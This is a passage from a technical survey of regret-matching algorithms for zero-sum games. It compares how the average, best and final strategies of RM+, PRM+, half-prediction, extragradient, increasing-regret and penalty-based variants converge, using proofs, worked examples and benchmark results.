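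Combining alternation and prediction also works better than using either alone, which suggests that they have different effects. Compared with simultaneous RM+, the median gap was about 42 times smaller with alternation, 260 times smaller with two-sided prediction and 8,300 times smaller with both. Prediction alone is less dependable. Simultaneous PRM+ beat alternating RM+ on most well-behaved matrix games, and by a factor of 14 in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc poker the simultaneous predictive methods were 19 to 70 times worse than alternating RM+.

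These experiments rule out some explanations but don't give a convergence rate. The theorem that separates the two algorithms on the 2×2 family assumes that the alternating player's strategy always stays away from pure actions, which Li and Huang checked over long runs but did not prove.

Nearly all of the measurements concern averages, but Li and Huang report final strategies for four games of the 2×2 family. In the game with a = 2, the equilibrium probability of the first action is 0.4 for both players. In the second half of a run of a million iterations, alternating RM+ stayed within 0.027 of this value, while the algorithm with the temporary forecast deviated by as much as 0.6. A deviation of 0.027 leaves the column player exploitable for at most 0.08, whereas a pure column strategy, which deviates by 0.4 or 0.6, is exploitable for at least 0.8. However, alternating RM+ does not converge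 in every game, as the 3×3 game in the previous section shows.

### Alternating regret

For a guarantee on final strategies, Nguyen and colleagues change what counts as regret. Under alternating updates, the column player's strategy yₜ faces two row strategies, first xₜ and then xₜ₊₁. Ordinary regret compares only the first with the best fixed action. Alternating regret counts both:

Alt-Reg_row = max over z of Σₜ (Ayₜ) · (2z − xₜ − xₜ₊₁)

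where z is any fixed strategy. The column player's alternating regret similarly counts yₜ₋₁ and yₜ against xₜ. When one adds the two regrets, almost everything cancels:

Alt-Reg_row + Alt-Reg_col = 2T × Gap(x̄, ȳ) + x₁ᵀAy₀ − xᵀ_{T+1}Ay_T

The two leftover terms come from the beginning and end of the run, and their difference is at most the range of the payoffs. So if both alternating regrets stay below a constant, the gap of the uniform averages shrinks like 1/T.

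To keep them below a constant, the proof uses an inequality of this form for each player:

Alt-Reg ≤ α + β × (sum of squared changes in the player's payoffs) − γ × (sum of squared changes in the player's own strategy)

One player's payoffs change only when the other player's strategy changes. If β is small enough compared with γ, the negative term in each player's inequality outweighs the positive term in the other's, and only the constants α remain.

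The inequality holds for half-prediction RM+ (HPRM+), the version of PRM+ with half the forecast:

xₜ₊₁(a) is proportional to [Qₜ(a) + ½ gₜ(a)]⁺

HPRM+ can also switch to a worse reply. In the example with payoffs (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.15), the probability of the better action falls from 60% to 56%. Its stored vector can get shorter too, which is one of the obstacles to a proof for PRM+. With half prediction, however, the quantity

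‖Qₜ‖² − ½ ‖Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁‖²

never decreases, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Shrinkage in one round therefore cannot build up over a long run, and the strategy cannot jump about for ever because of a vanishing stored vector. Increasing-regret methods get the same protection by forcing the stored vector never to shrink, which requires solving an extra equation in every update.

No inequality of the above form can hold for HPRM+ with ordinary regret, so the change to alternating regret is necessary. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a payoff sequence on which the ordinary regret of HPRM+ stays between 0 and 3 and the payoffs settle down, but the sum of squared changes in the strategy is infinite. The alternating regret on the same sequence falls towards minus infinity, because it includes the player's gains from changing strategy.

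### From averages to single strategies

A particular pair of strategies can have a large gap even when the average gap is small, so Nguyen and colleagues also bound what a player could have gained in each round. For HPRM+, the gain of a best response to yₜ over xₜ and its gain over xₜ₊₁ add up to at most √5 times the distance that the row player's stored vector moves in that round. The same holds for the column player. The sum of the squared movements over the whole run is finite, and so is the sum of the squared gaps of the current strategies.

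If the squared gaps of all rounds add up to at most C², the smallest gap among the first T rounds is at most C/√T, which is the best-iterate rate. Because the sum is finite, the gaps must also tend to zero, so the final strategies converge to the set of equilibria. The constant C depends on the game, and the result gives no rate for the final strategies, so a run could stop at an iteration much worse than the best one.

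In a game with many equilibria, the strategies could drift forever from one equilibrium to another even if the gap tends to zero. Nguyen and colleagues rule this out as well. Because the strategy space is compact and the gap tends to zero, some subsequence of the iterations converges to an equilibrium. The proof compares the directions of the two stored vectors with that equilibrium and shows that the mismatch has a limit. The mismatch tends to zero along the subsequence, so its limit is zero and the whole run converges to that equilibrium.

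These results hold for every two-player zero-sum matrix game, even one without a strict or unique equilibrium, and the rule has no step size to tune.

### Why one half

One half is the only fixed multiplier of the forecast for which the inequality above holds for every bounded sequence of payoffs. A multiplier of 0 gives RM+, and a multiplier of 1 gives PRM+. For multipliers above one half, Nguyen and colleagues built payoff sequences from blocks, each a scaled-down copy of the one before. The stored regrets shrink by the same factor as the payoffs, so the strategies keep repeating the same large movements while the alternating regret stays bounded. An idea from a conversation with the AI model GPT-6 Astra inspired this construction. For multipliers below one half, another sequence makes the alternating regret grow like √T even though the payoffs barely vary.

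Failing on an invented sequence does not mean failing in self-play, where the payoffs come from another learner. To see what happens there, Nguyen and colleagues ran three smaller multipliers against one half for a billion iterations, always with alternating updates:

| Multiplier | Game | Gap of the uniform average shrinks like | Final strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3×3 game of the previous section | about T^−0.5 | large, oscillating gap |
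| 0.01 | 11,002 actions per player | T^−0.49 | large, oscillating gap |
| 1/3 | 177,702 actions per player | T^−0.51 | large, oscillating gap |
| 1/2 | all three | about T^−1 | gap down to the limit of numerical precision |

With the multiplier of 1/3, the gap of the current strategies stayed at or above 0.45 throughout three late windows of 200,000 iterations, and its minimum rose slightly from one window to the next. This multiplier matters because a published CFR variant, SAPCFR+, uses it. But the two large games are artificial. Each is a 3×3 game with thousands of identical copies of one action for each player, and Nguyen and colleagues searched for the number of copies that would cause failure. The results show that smaller forecasts can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary games.

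### A game where the order of updates decides

The earlier section mentioned a game on which HPRM+ fails with simultaneous updates and converges with alternating ones. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action added:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Fourth** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

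The fourth action is worse than each of the others whatever the opponent plays, so no equilibrium uses it. The only equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The fourth action makes the players leave their uniform starting strategy, which they would never do in plain rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all four actions equally often, rock earns 1 while paper and scissors earn 3/4 each, because rock does best against the fourth action.

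With simultaneous updates, both players always use the same strategy. After round 1 they both play (2/5, 3/10, 3/10, 0), and they never return to the fourth action, which loses at least 3 every time. From then on they play rock-paper-scissors, starting with unequal probabilities on the three actions.

Let S be the total of a player's stored regrets. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors always add up to zero, so S cannot fall, and Nguyen and colleagues show that it grows without limit. A vector that spreads S evenly over three actions has squared length S²/3. After HPRM+ has reset one of the three regrets to zero, the squared length of the stored vector is always at least S²/2 − 1. For large S, this is almost the squared length of a vector that spreads S evenly over only two actions. The strategy therefore stays about as far from equilibrium as an even mixture of two actions, and the gap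 cannot settle below 1/√3, or about 0.58. RM+ has the same bound on ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

With alternating updates, the column player first moves to (2/5, 3/10, 3/10, 0), as before. The row player, still at the uniform strategy, then updates against this new strategy and moves to about (0.33, 0.37, 0.29, 0). The gap is 0.07 in round 2 and 0.10 in round 3, compared with 0.20 and 0.32 under simultaneous updates. The strategies then circle the equilibrium in ever smaller loops, and the theorem guarantees that they converge to it. Both runs use the same game, rule and starting point, so the difference is due only to the order of the updates.

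### Final strategies and averages in benchmark games

Evidence that the final strategy can be the better output is older than these theorems. It includes Tammelin's early tests and the 2015 paper on solving heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em with CFR+, which Cai and colleagues cite for the finding that the final strategy of alternating CFR+ may do better than the average. The convergence of alternating PRM+ on the 3×3 game also suggests that the final strategy can be better.

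Nguyen and colleagues provide a broader test. They ran six CFR variants, all with alternating updates, on 15 games. The smallest was Kuhn poker, with 12 information sets, and the largest was a late-stage situation from no-limit hold'em with about 6.7 million. For every run they measured the exploitability of three outputs at the same checkpoints:

- the final strategy,
- the uniform average,
- an average with the steep schedule whose exponent falls from 30 to 25.

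In most games, the final strategy and the late-weighted average were both far less exploitable than the uniform average. The late-weighted average's exploitability stayed close to the final strategy's and usually ended slightly lower, because the weighting all but discards the poor early strategies and evens out some of the remaining oscillation.

The uniform average is more exploitable than the final strategy in most of these games, but the late-weighted average is usually slightly less exploitable. Storing that average requires a second table. A program without room for one gives up little by returning the final strategy, at least when the variant and game resemble those in the tests.

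In some games, the choice of rule had a larger effect than the choice between the final strategy and the late-weighted average. Nguyen and colleagues counted the iterations each variant needed before either of these reached a given exploitability, measured as half the duality gap. The table divides the count for PCFR+, which uses the full forecast, by the count for HPCFR+, which uses half. Values above 1 mean that HPCFR+ needed fewer iterations.

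| Game | Information sets | Target 10⁻³ | Target 10⁻⁶ | Target 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Pursuit–evasion | 2,100 | 3.17 | 65.91 | more than 312 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided | 5,120 | 2.47 | 8.21 | 4.03 |
| Leduc poker, nine ranks | 9,288 | 1.00 | 0.52 | neither reached it |
| Battleship | 81,027 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

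HPCFR+, PCFR+ or both reached the target in 33 combinations of game and target. HPCFR+ needed fewer iterations than PCFR+ in 20 of these, more in 6 and about the same number in 7. In the pursuit–evasion game, PCFR+ failed to reach the strictest target within 50,000 iterations, but in Battleship HPCFR+ needed nearly three times as many iterations as PCFR+ to reach that target. A discounted variant, DCFR+, was the fastest on the hold'em situations, which agrees with the earlier finding that discounting suits large poker games.

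Half prediction has good results in these sequential games, but the theorems cover only matrix games, so there is no proof that its final strategies converge in CFR.

### What is unproved for alternating PRM+

There is no general proof that the average, the best iterate or the final strategy of alternating PRM+ with the full forecast converges to an equilibrium, even in matrix games. Still, its CFR version, PCFR+, has been the fastest method on most non-poker benchmarks. It is also the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first program to reach superhuman strength in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board.

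The √T bound on each player's ordinary regret still holds, but it does not cover the extra term that alternating updates introduce. Forecasts can push that term in the wrong direction, as in the example where the better action lost probability. The approach through alternating regret also fails in its general form, because the full forecast uses a multiplier above one half. Hait and colleagues proved in 2025 that the alternating regret of PRM+ can reach order √T against suitably chosen payoffs.

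Any proof of the fast rates seen in experiments will therefore have to use the fact that the payoffs come from self-play. Nguyen and colleagues ran alternating PRM+ on a 3×3 game with payoffs between −200 and 202. Both players' stored vectors shrank between iterations 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is an obstacle to the existing proofs, but the gap of the uniform average still fell at roughly 1/T. Nguyen and colleagues saw alternating play stall only with multipliers below one half, and whether it stalls on any game with the full forecast is an open question.

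## Regret-matching variants whose final strategy provably converges

Half-prediction RM+ depends on alternating updates to converge, so simultaneous play needs a larger change to the rule. Either keeping the sum of the stored regrets above a fixed level or preventing the length of the stored regret vector from decreasing is enough.

### A floor under the stored regrets

Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues traced the slow convergence of PRM+'s averages to the jumps caused by tiny stored regrets. In the same 2023 paper, they proposed keeping the sum of each player's stored regrets at 1 or more. In the earlier example, where the sum was 0.001, a regret of 0.009 raised an action's probability from 0 to 90%. With a sum of 1, the same regret raises it to 0.9%.

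Let z stand for both players' stored vectors, and G(z) for the regrets that the corresponding strategies have against each other. Let P(z) be the nearest point to z at which no entry is negative and each player's total is at least 1. If resetting the negative entries to zero leaves a total of 1 or more, P does nothing else. Extragradient RM+ (ExRM+) then computes, with a step size η,

z′ₜ = P(zₜ + η G(zₜ))

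zₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ + η G(z′ₜ))

It makes a trial step, measures the regrets there, and takes the real step from the original point with those regrets. This requires computing the payoffs twice per round. Smooth predictive RM+ (SPRM+) computes them once, because its trial step reuses the regrets of the previous round:

zₜ = P(wₜ + η G(zₜ₋₁))

wₜ₊₁ = P(wₜ + η G(zₜ))

The step size must be below 1/L for ExRM+ and at most 1/(8L) for SPRM+, where L is √6 times the largest singular value of the payoff matrix times the larger of the two players' action counts. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies L by ten but leaves the floor of 1 unchanged, so these methods lose the scale invariance of RM+ and need tuning for each game.

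Cai and colleagues proved that the final strategies of both methods converge. The obstacle was that an update can approach some stored vectors that represent an equilibrium while moving away from others. The proof uses the balanced ones, in which both players store their equilibrium strategies multiplied by the same number a. The update direction G(z) never points away from these. In the row player's part of the calculation the expected payoff of the current strategies appears with a minus sign, and in the column player's part with a plus sign. With equal multipliers the two cancel, which leaves

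a × (x*ᵀAy − xᵀAy*)

This is never negative, because x* guarantees at least the value of the game and y* concedes at most that value. With unequal multipliers, as in the earlier example that stored (1, 0) and (5, 0), the expected payoff does not cancel and the sum can be negative.

In ExRM+, the squared distance to every balanced solution z* therefore falls in each round by at least

(1 − η²L²) × ‖z′ₜ − zₜ‖²

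The squared lengths of the trial steps then have a finite sum, and the gap of the next strategies is at most 12/η times the length of the trial step. So the gap tends to zero, and with a suitable step size the best of the first T iterates has a gap of at most 24L/√T times the initial distance to z*. The constant L depends on the payoffs and the number of actions, but not on any finer property of the game.

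As with half-prediction RM+, the proof also has to show that a run cannot drift among equilibria forever. If a run kept returning close to two different points, both would have to be equally far from every balanced solution, because the run's distance to each balanced solution never increases. Cai and colleagues show that at most two points can satisfy this. Since the steps shrink to zero, the run cannot keep jumping between two separate points, so it must converge to one. The theorem gives no convergence rate for the final strategy.

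### Restarting

Every matrix game has a constant c > 0 such that the gap of any strategy pair is at least c times its distance to the nearest equilibrium. Together with the best-iterate bound, this implies that some iterate within the first 48²L²/c² iterations is at most half as far from the equilibria as the starting point. Restarting from such an iterate each time would halve the distance again within the same number of iterations, which is linear convergence.

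The program can measure the length of the trial step, which bounds its unknown distance to the equilibria. Cai and colleagues' version of ExRM+ restarts for the k-th time when the trial step is shorter than a constant divided by 2ᵏ. Each restart replaces the stored vectors with the current strategies, so both totals return to 1. The method does not need the value of c. A similar test works for SPRM+, and the final strategies of both restarted methods converge linearly.

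The guaranteed convergence is very slow. In matching pennies, L is about 9.8 and c is √2, so the bound allows 110,592 iterations for a single halving. Actual runs are far faster. On the 3×3 game where RM+, PRM+ and alternating RM+ stall at a gap of about 0.1, ExRM+ and SPRM+ reached the limit of numerical precision after about 1,000 iterations, even without restarts. Restarting made them faster still on some games. Cai and colleagues picked the best of five step sizes for each method that needed one.

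### Stored regrets that never shrink

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on scale-invariant regret matching, looked for a repair without a step size. The length of RM+'s stored vector never falls, while that of PRM+ can. Their rule, increasing-regret PRM+ (IR-PRM+), keeps the forecast but forces the length to stay the same when the player adds it. Given a stored vector Q and a forecast m of the next payoffs, each round has three steps:

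1. Find the number γ for which [Q + m − γ]⁺ has the same length as Q.
2. Set r = Q + m − γ and play each action in proportion to [r]⁺.
3. Observe the payoffs u, compute e, the regrets of the strategy just played against the forecast error u − m, and store [r + e]⁺.

PRM+ discards its forecast after each round and adds the full regrets to the old vector, whereas IR-PRM+ keeps the forecast in the stored vector and later adds only a correction.

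Suppose a player stores (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The latest payoffs were (2, 0), and the player mixed evenly and earned 1, so the latest regrets are (1, −1). PRM+ adds these regrets to the stored vector and plays in proportion to (4, 3). IR-PRM+ instead adds the payoffs and subtracts γ = 1, which also gives (4, 3), again of length 5. If the next payoffs are also (2, 0), the forecast was perfect, so IR-PRM+ makes no correction and stores (4, 3). PRM+ adds its new regrets, (6/7, −8/7), to the old vector and stores (27/7, 20/7), whose length is only 4.80. If the next payoffs are (0, 0) instead, IR-PRM+ makes a correction of (−6/7, 8/7), which is at right angles to (4, 3), so the length rises to 5.20.

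A perfect forecast therefore leaves the length unchanged, and a wrong one can only increase it. The length matters because it acts as the inverse of a step size. A strategy is the stored vector divided by its total, S, so adding regrets g changes the strategy by roughly g/S, like a gradient step of size 1/S. In PRM+ this step size can grow during a run, which destabilises the strategies. In IR-PRM+ the length never falls, so the steps cannot keep getting longer.

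Zhang and colleagues tested this interpretation by building a gradient method, AdOGD, whose step size falls as forecast errors accumulate. It mostly performed as well as IR-PRM+. They conclude that little is special about regret matching apart from its choice of step size.

### Why the length stops growing

For the convergence proof, Zhang and colleagues use extragradient forecasts and call the resulting algorithm IREG-PRM+. Let x̃ and ỹ be the strategies that the stored vectors represent before the forecast. The row player's forecast is its payoff vector against ỹ, and the column player's is its payoff vector against x̃. The row player's forecast error is then A(y − ỹ), which is small if the column player's forecast barely changes its strategy.

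Writing N for the length of a player's stored vector and n for the player's number of actions, the regret after T rounds satisfies

Reg ≤ N_{T+1} − (1/2n) Σₜ Nₜ ‖xₜ − x̃ₜ‖²

The subtracted term comes from comparing the real player with one that receives the forecast in many tiny instalments. With instalments, RM+ would move gradually from x̃ to x and earn the payoffs of the strategies in between. The real player uses x from the start, which does better against the forecast payoffs than those strategies do, so its regret is lower.

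The rest of the argument shows that N stays bounded:

- The two players' regrets never add up to less than zero, so the subtracted terms add up to at most the sum of the two lengths.
- The lengths never fall, so the squared movements ‖x − x̃‖² and ‖y − ỹ‖² over the whole run add up to at most a constant times the sum of the lengths.
- In each round, a player's squared length grows by at most the squared size of its correction, which is at most a constant times the opponent's squared movement.

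The sum of the squared lengths is therefore at most a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the lengths. Because squares grow faster than lengths, this bounds the length of both vectors.

Each player's regret is at most N and so stays below a constant, which makes the gap of the uniform averages shrink like 1/T. The squared movements have a finite sum, and a round with a small movement has a gap of the same order, so the best iterate's gap shrinks like 1/√T, as it did for half-prediction RM+. The constants depend on the game, partly through the length of the stored vectors when they first become positive.

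Zhang and colleagues extended these results to CFR. Their proof can no longer rely on the sum of the two regrets being non-negative, so it uses a weighted sum of the regrets at all decision points, which is non-negative. Each weight is proportional to the probability that the player's own equilibrium moves reach that point. The argument works if the game has what they call a full-reach equilibrium, one that gives every decision point a positive weight. IR-PRM+ does not need the weights, because rescaling the payoffs at a decision point does not change its strategies.

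Kuhn poker meets this condition because, in one of its equilibria, player 1 always passes first and so reaches all of its later decision points, and player 2 makes only one decision per deal. The condition fails in games where every equilibrium avoids some decision point. The constants grow as the smallest reach probability falls.

### Forecasting from the previous round

Extragradient forecasts double the number of payoff computations, which take up most of the time in a large game. Using the previous round's payoffs as the forecast, as PRM+ does, avoids the extra computations, but Zhang and colleagues left open whether the guarantees still hold. The difficulty is that the row player's forecast error is now A(yₜ − yₜ₋₁), which depends on the opponent's whole movement since the last round. The subtracted term in the regret bound controls only the part of that movement caused by the new forecast,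 not the earlier part, from yₜ₋₁ to ỹₜ, caused by the correction.

Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, found that, for a player with k actions, the square of this remaining part is at most 2(1 + √k)² times the relative growth in the stored vector's length in that round. Corrections are always at right angles to the vector, so any change in its direction also makes it longer. Over all rounds, this growth adds up only to the logarithm of the length, so it cannot outweigh the square in the argument above.

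The proof shows that single-call IR-PRM+, named for computing the payoffs once per round, has the same 1/T and 1/√T rates and that the gap of its final strategies tends to zero. These results hold for simultaneous and alternating updates, and for CFR in games with a full-reach equilibrium. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, with alternating updates in matrix games, the strategies converge to a single equilibrium.

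### Linear convergence without restarts

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gap of IR-PRM+'s final strategies shrank by a roughly constant factor per round, which their theorems did not explain. Li and Huang's explanation, for IREG-PRM+, is that the two lengths level off, which they call saturation, so the algorithm's adaptive step size tends to a positive limit. They also adapted Nguyen and colleagues' argument for alternating updates to prove that the final strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every matrix game.

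To obtain a convergence rate, Li and Huang assume that the equilibrium is unique. Near the equilibrium, the stored regret of every action it does not use becomes exactly zero after one round and stays zero. The update rule no longer resets any other entries, so it is smooth there, and each round multiplies the remaining error by nearly the same matrix.

The speed depends on two quantities. One is the limiting step size, η = 1/√(S₁S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are the limits of the players' total stored regrets. The other is the matrix B, which is the payoff matrix restricted to the actions used in equilibrium, with the value of the game subtracted from every entry. For each nonzero singular value σ of B, one component of the error shrinks per round by a factor of

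√(1 − (ησ)² + (ησ)⁴)

This is below 1 exactly when ησ is below 1, and the component with the largest factor determines the speed of the run.

The 2×2 game from the previous section with a = 2 has payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, and its value is 1/5. Subtracting the value from each payoff gives B, which has entries 1.8, −1.2, −1.2 and 0.8 and one nonzero singular value, 2.6. If both totals settle at 4, then ησ = 0.65, the factor is 0.87, and the gap falls tenfold about every 16 rounds. If they settle at 26, then ησ = 0.1, the factor is 0.995, and the gap takes about 460 rounds to fall tenfold. Long stored vectors therefore make the final phase slow, and Li and Huang do not determine where the lengths settle.

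They also do not prove that the limiting step size is always small enough. They do prove that limits with ησ > 1 are unstable, meaning that almost all nearby runs that start on the equilibrium's actions move away. The lengths then keep growing, which reduces the step size. The limit was measurable in 184 of their 216 random games. In all 184, ησ for the largest singular value was below 1, with a median of 0.79 and a maximum of 0.9985. In the 155 games where they could fit a rate to the measured gaps, the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000.

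The growth of the stored vector also indicates progress and takes little computation to measure. Near the equilibrium, the increase in squared length per round is proportional to the squared gap, up to constant factors, so a hundredfold drop in the increase means roughly a tenfold drop in the gap. No theorem covers sequential games, but a similar quantity, the sum of squared corrections over all decision points, had correlations with the gap of 0.998 in Kuhn poker and 0.997 in Leduc poker on logarithmic scales. A program could use this sum to judge when to stop, computing best responses only occasionally.

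### What the single-call version saves

Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, later repeated the analysis for single-call IR-PRM+. The matrix B and the step size η play the same roles, but the stability limits are tighter:

| Version | Payoff computations per round | Stable if ησ is below | Best possible factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
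| IREG-PRM+ | 2 | 1 | 0.866 |
| Single-call, simultaneous | 1 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | 0.707 |
| Single-call, alternating | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.707 |

For small ησ, one alternating round reduces the error about as much as two simultaneous rounds. Li and Huang tested three values of ησ between the two limits (0.60, 0.63 and 0.65) by rescaling the stored vectors of converged alternating runs and then disturbing them slightly. Every run that continued with simultaneous updates moved away from the equilibrium, while every run that continued with alternating updates stayed.

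The single-call version computes payoffs half as many times per iteration as IREG-PRM+, the extragradient version. However, its stored vectors settle at lengths about 1.7 times those of IREG-PRM+, so its steps are shorter. Per payoff computation, its convergence rate (the logarithm of the shrinking factor) was 2.08 times that of IREG-PRM+ in games with three actions per player, but only 0.68 times in games with 50. It therefore needs fewer payoff computations than IREG-PRM+ to reach a given accuracy in small games, but more in larger ones.

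### Linear rates and the lower bound

These results are compatible with Cai and colleagues' theorem on optimistic FTRL, which rules out any useful bound on the final gap that depends only on the number of rounds and actions. They would be compatible even with a version of the theorem for regret matching. Such a lower bound means that for any number of rounds, there is a game in which the final strategy is still poor. Linear convergence concerns a fixed game, and both the rate and the round at which it sets in can depend on that game.

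Li and Huang's formula shows how bad the dependence can be. One of their test families has the payoff matrix

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 + λ | 1 − λ |
| **Row 3** | −1 | 1 − λ | 1 + λ |

For every positive λ, the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for both players and the value is 0. The singular values of B are 3 and 2λ. For λ = 1, the step size in the run settled where ησ is 0.73 for the largest singular value, and by the formula the error halves about every 7 rounds. For λ = 100, ησ is again 0.73 for the largest singular value but only 0.011 for the smallest, so the error in that direction takes about 11,700 rounds to halve. The algorithm has only one effective step size, and a step small enough for the direction with singular value 200 is far too small for the direction with singular value 3.

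Dividing all payoffs by 101 brings them into the range from −1 to 1 without affecting the algorithm, which is scale-invariant. Increasing λ can make the rate arbitrarily slow. The restarted methods have the same weakness because their guaranteed rate depends on c. Other rules do have uniform rates for the final strategy, such as 1/√T for optimistic gradient descent-ascent and 1/T for the A2L construction.

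### The guarantees side by side

In the table, "converges" means that the gap of the final strategy tends to zero, but no rate is known. The 1/T rate for restarted methods holds because their gaps have a finite sum and the gap of an average is never larger than the average of the gaps.

| Rule | Average | Best iterate | Final strategy | Games | Tuning | Rates for single strategies depend on the game |
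|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM+, simultaneous | 1/√T | none | converges if there is a strict equilibrium | matrix; average also in CFR | none | no rate |
| ExRM+, SPRM+ | 1/T | 1/√T | converges | matrix | step size | no |
| ExRM+, SPRM+ with restarts | 1/T | linear | linear | matrix | step size | yes |
| IREG-PRM+ | 1/T | 1/√T | converges; linear near a unique equilibrium if ησ < 1 | matrix; average and best iterate also in CFR with a full-reach equilibrium | none | yes |
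| Single-call IR-PRM+ | 1/T | 1/√T | converges; linear near a unique equilibrium if ησ is below its limit | matrix; all but the linear rate also in CFR with a full-reach equilibrium | none | yes |
| Half-prediction RM+, alternating | 1/T | 1/√T | converges | matrix | none | yes |

### Measured speed

Li and Huang's paper on the single-call version compares several of these rules on 240 random games with 3 to 50 actions per player. In runs of 30,000 rounds, they recorded the round after which the gap of the current strategies stayed below 10⁻⁶. The medians count only the games that a method solved, which makes methods that fail on the hard ones look better than they are. Li and Huang tuned the step size of optimistic gradient descent-ascent, while the IR-PRM+ variants and PRM+ need no tuning.

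| Rule | Payoff computations per round | Games solved, out of 240 | Median rounds, 5 actions | Median rounds, 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREG-PRM+ | 2 | 236 | 102 | 8,161 |
| Single-call IR-PRM+, alternating | 1 | 228 | 80 | 11,174 |
| Single-call IR-PRM+, simultaneous | 1 | 218 | 73 | 14,441 |
| Optimistic gradient descent-ascent | 1 | 216 | 52 | 14,273 |
| SPRM+ | 1 | 200 | 762 | 11,912 |
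| PRM+ | 1 | 167 | 13 | 12,309 |

PRM+ has no guarantee for its final strategy and failed on 73 games, including 10 of the 48 with five actions. On the other five-action games, it was more than five times as fast as any version of IR-PRM+. SPRM+, whose final strategy provably converges, was by far the slowest method on small games. IREG-PRM+ was the most reliable, but it computed payoffs twice as many times in its 30,000 rounds as the other methods did in theirs. Finding γ also takes time. With 50 actions, a round of single-call IR-PRM+ took six times as long as a round that only projects onto the set of valid strategies, which is the main step in gradient descent-ascent.

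Alternating PRM+ beat every other method on Cai and colleagues' 25 random 10-by-15 games, although there is no proof that even its average strategy converges. The other methods included ExRM+, SPRM+ and two gradient methods with tuned step sizes.

In sequential games the ranking varies. Zhang and colleagues ran IR-PRM+, AdOGD, PRM+ and discounted CFR on the 3×3 game and five sequential games, and no algorithm was best in all six. Nearly all of them had final strategies that seemed to converge linearly, except discounted CFR and the simultaneous and extragradient versions of PRM+. Alternating PRM+ seemed to converge linearly even without a proof that it does. Alternation helped every method, but it helped PRM+ much more than IR-PRM+ or AdOGD. When they counted payoff computations instead of rounds, an alternating or simultaneous version beat the extragradient version in all six games, even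 though their theorems covered only the extragradient version of IR-PRM+.

Nguyen and colleagues' tests on 15 sequential games show the same pattern. Their half-prediction variant of CFR has no convergence proof for sequential games, while single-call IR-PRM+ has one for those with a full-reach equilibrium. With alternating updates for both, the half-prediction variant still needed fewer iterations and less computing time on most of the games. Part of the time saved comes from not having to find γ at every decision point, but the variant also made more progress per iteration.

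## Adding a penalty to the game so that the final strategy converges

The methods in the previous section change the learning rule. Another family keeps a simple rule and instead changes the payoffs, penalising players for moving away from a reference strategy. The altered game has only one equilibrium, and the penalty pulls the strategies towards it. Because this equilibrium usually differs from those of the original game, the algorithm makes it the new reference and repeats the process.

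### One altered game

In matching pennies, let a and b again be the players' probabilities of heads minus 1/2, so that the row player's expected payoff is 4ab. Let a₀ and b₀ be the corresponding numbers for the reference strategies. If each player pays μ/2 times the squared distance between its strategy and its reference, and the opponent receives the payment, the row player's payoff becomes

4ab − μ(a − a₀)² + μ(b − b₀)²

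The game is still zero-sum, but each player now has exactly one best response to any opposing strategy. As long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, these are a = a₀ + 2b/μ and b = b₀ − 2a/μ. Together they have one solution:

a = (μ²a₀ + 2μb₀) / (μ² + 4)

b = (μ²b₀ − 2μa₀) / (μ² + 4)

Suppose both references show heads 80% of the time, so a₀ and b₀ are 0.3, and μ is 1. The solution is a = 0.18 and b = −0.06, so the row player shows heads 68% of the time and the column player 44%. In the original game this pair has a gap of 0.48, compared with 1.2 for the reference pair.

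Gradient descent-ascent, which spirals outwards in the original game, can find this solution. With the penalty, its updates are

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + s[bₜ − (μ/2)(aₜ − a₀)]

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − s[aₜ + (μ/2)(bₜ − b₀)]

Each round multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 − sμ + s²(1 + μ²/4)). With s = 0.1 and μ = 1, this factor is 0.955, so the distance halves about every 15 rounds. Without the penalty, it doubled about every 140 rounds.

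If the reference never moves, the gap of 0.48 remains no matter how long the algorithm runs. A weaker penalty leaves a smaller error, about 0.06 for μ = 0.1, but it also pulls less strongly. With μ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the strategies drift very slowly outwards. Even with s = 0.05, the distance takes about 555 rounds to halve.

In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a bound of 2μ on the remaining error in any matrix game. At the equilibrium of the altered game, neither player can gain by deviating, so any gain in the original game must come with at least as large an increase in penalty. The squared distance between two strategies is at most 2, which limits each player's penalty, and therefore its gain, to μ.

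Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) is a learning method with a fixed reference strategy, often the uniform one. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, point out that its guarantee covers only a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions without fully committing to them, so its exploitability stays above zero. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, measured the gap of MMD's final strategies in matrix games after 5,000 steps. It was 0.0000 in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where the uniform strategy is the equilibrium. In random games, it was 0.12 with 10 actions per player and 0.14 with 12 actions for one player and 6 for the other.

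### Moving the reference

Making each solution the next reference removes the error. With μ = 1, the matching pennies example continues as follows:

| Times the reference has moved | Row player's heads | Column player's heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 68% | 44% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 51.2% | 41.6% | 0.19 |
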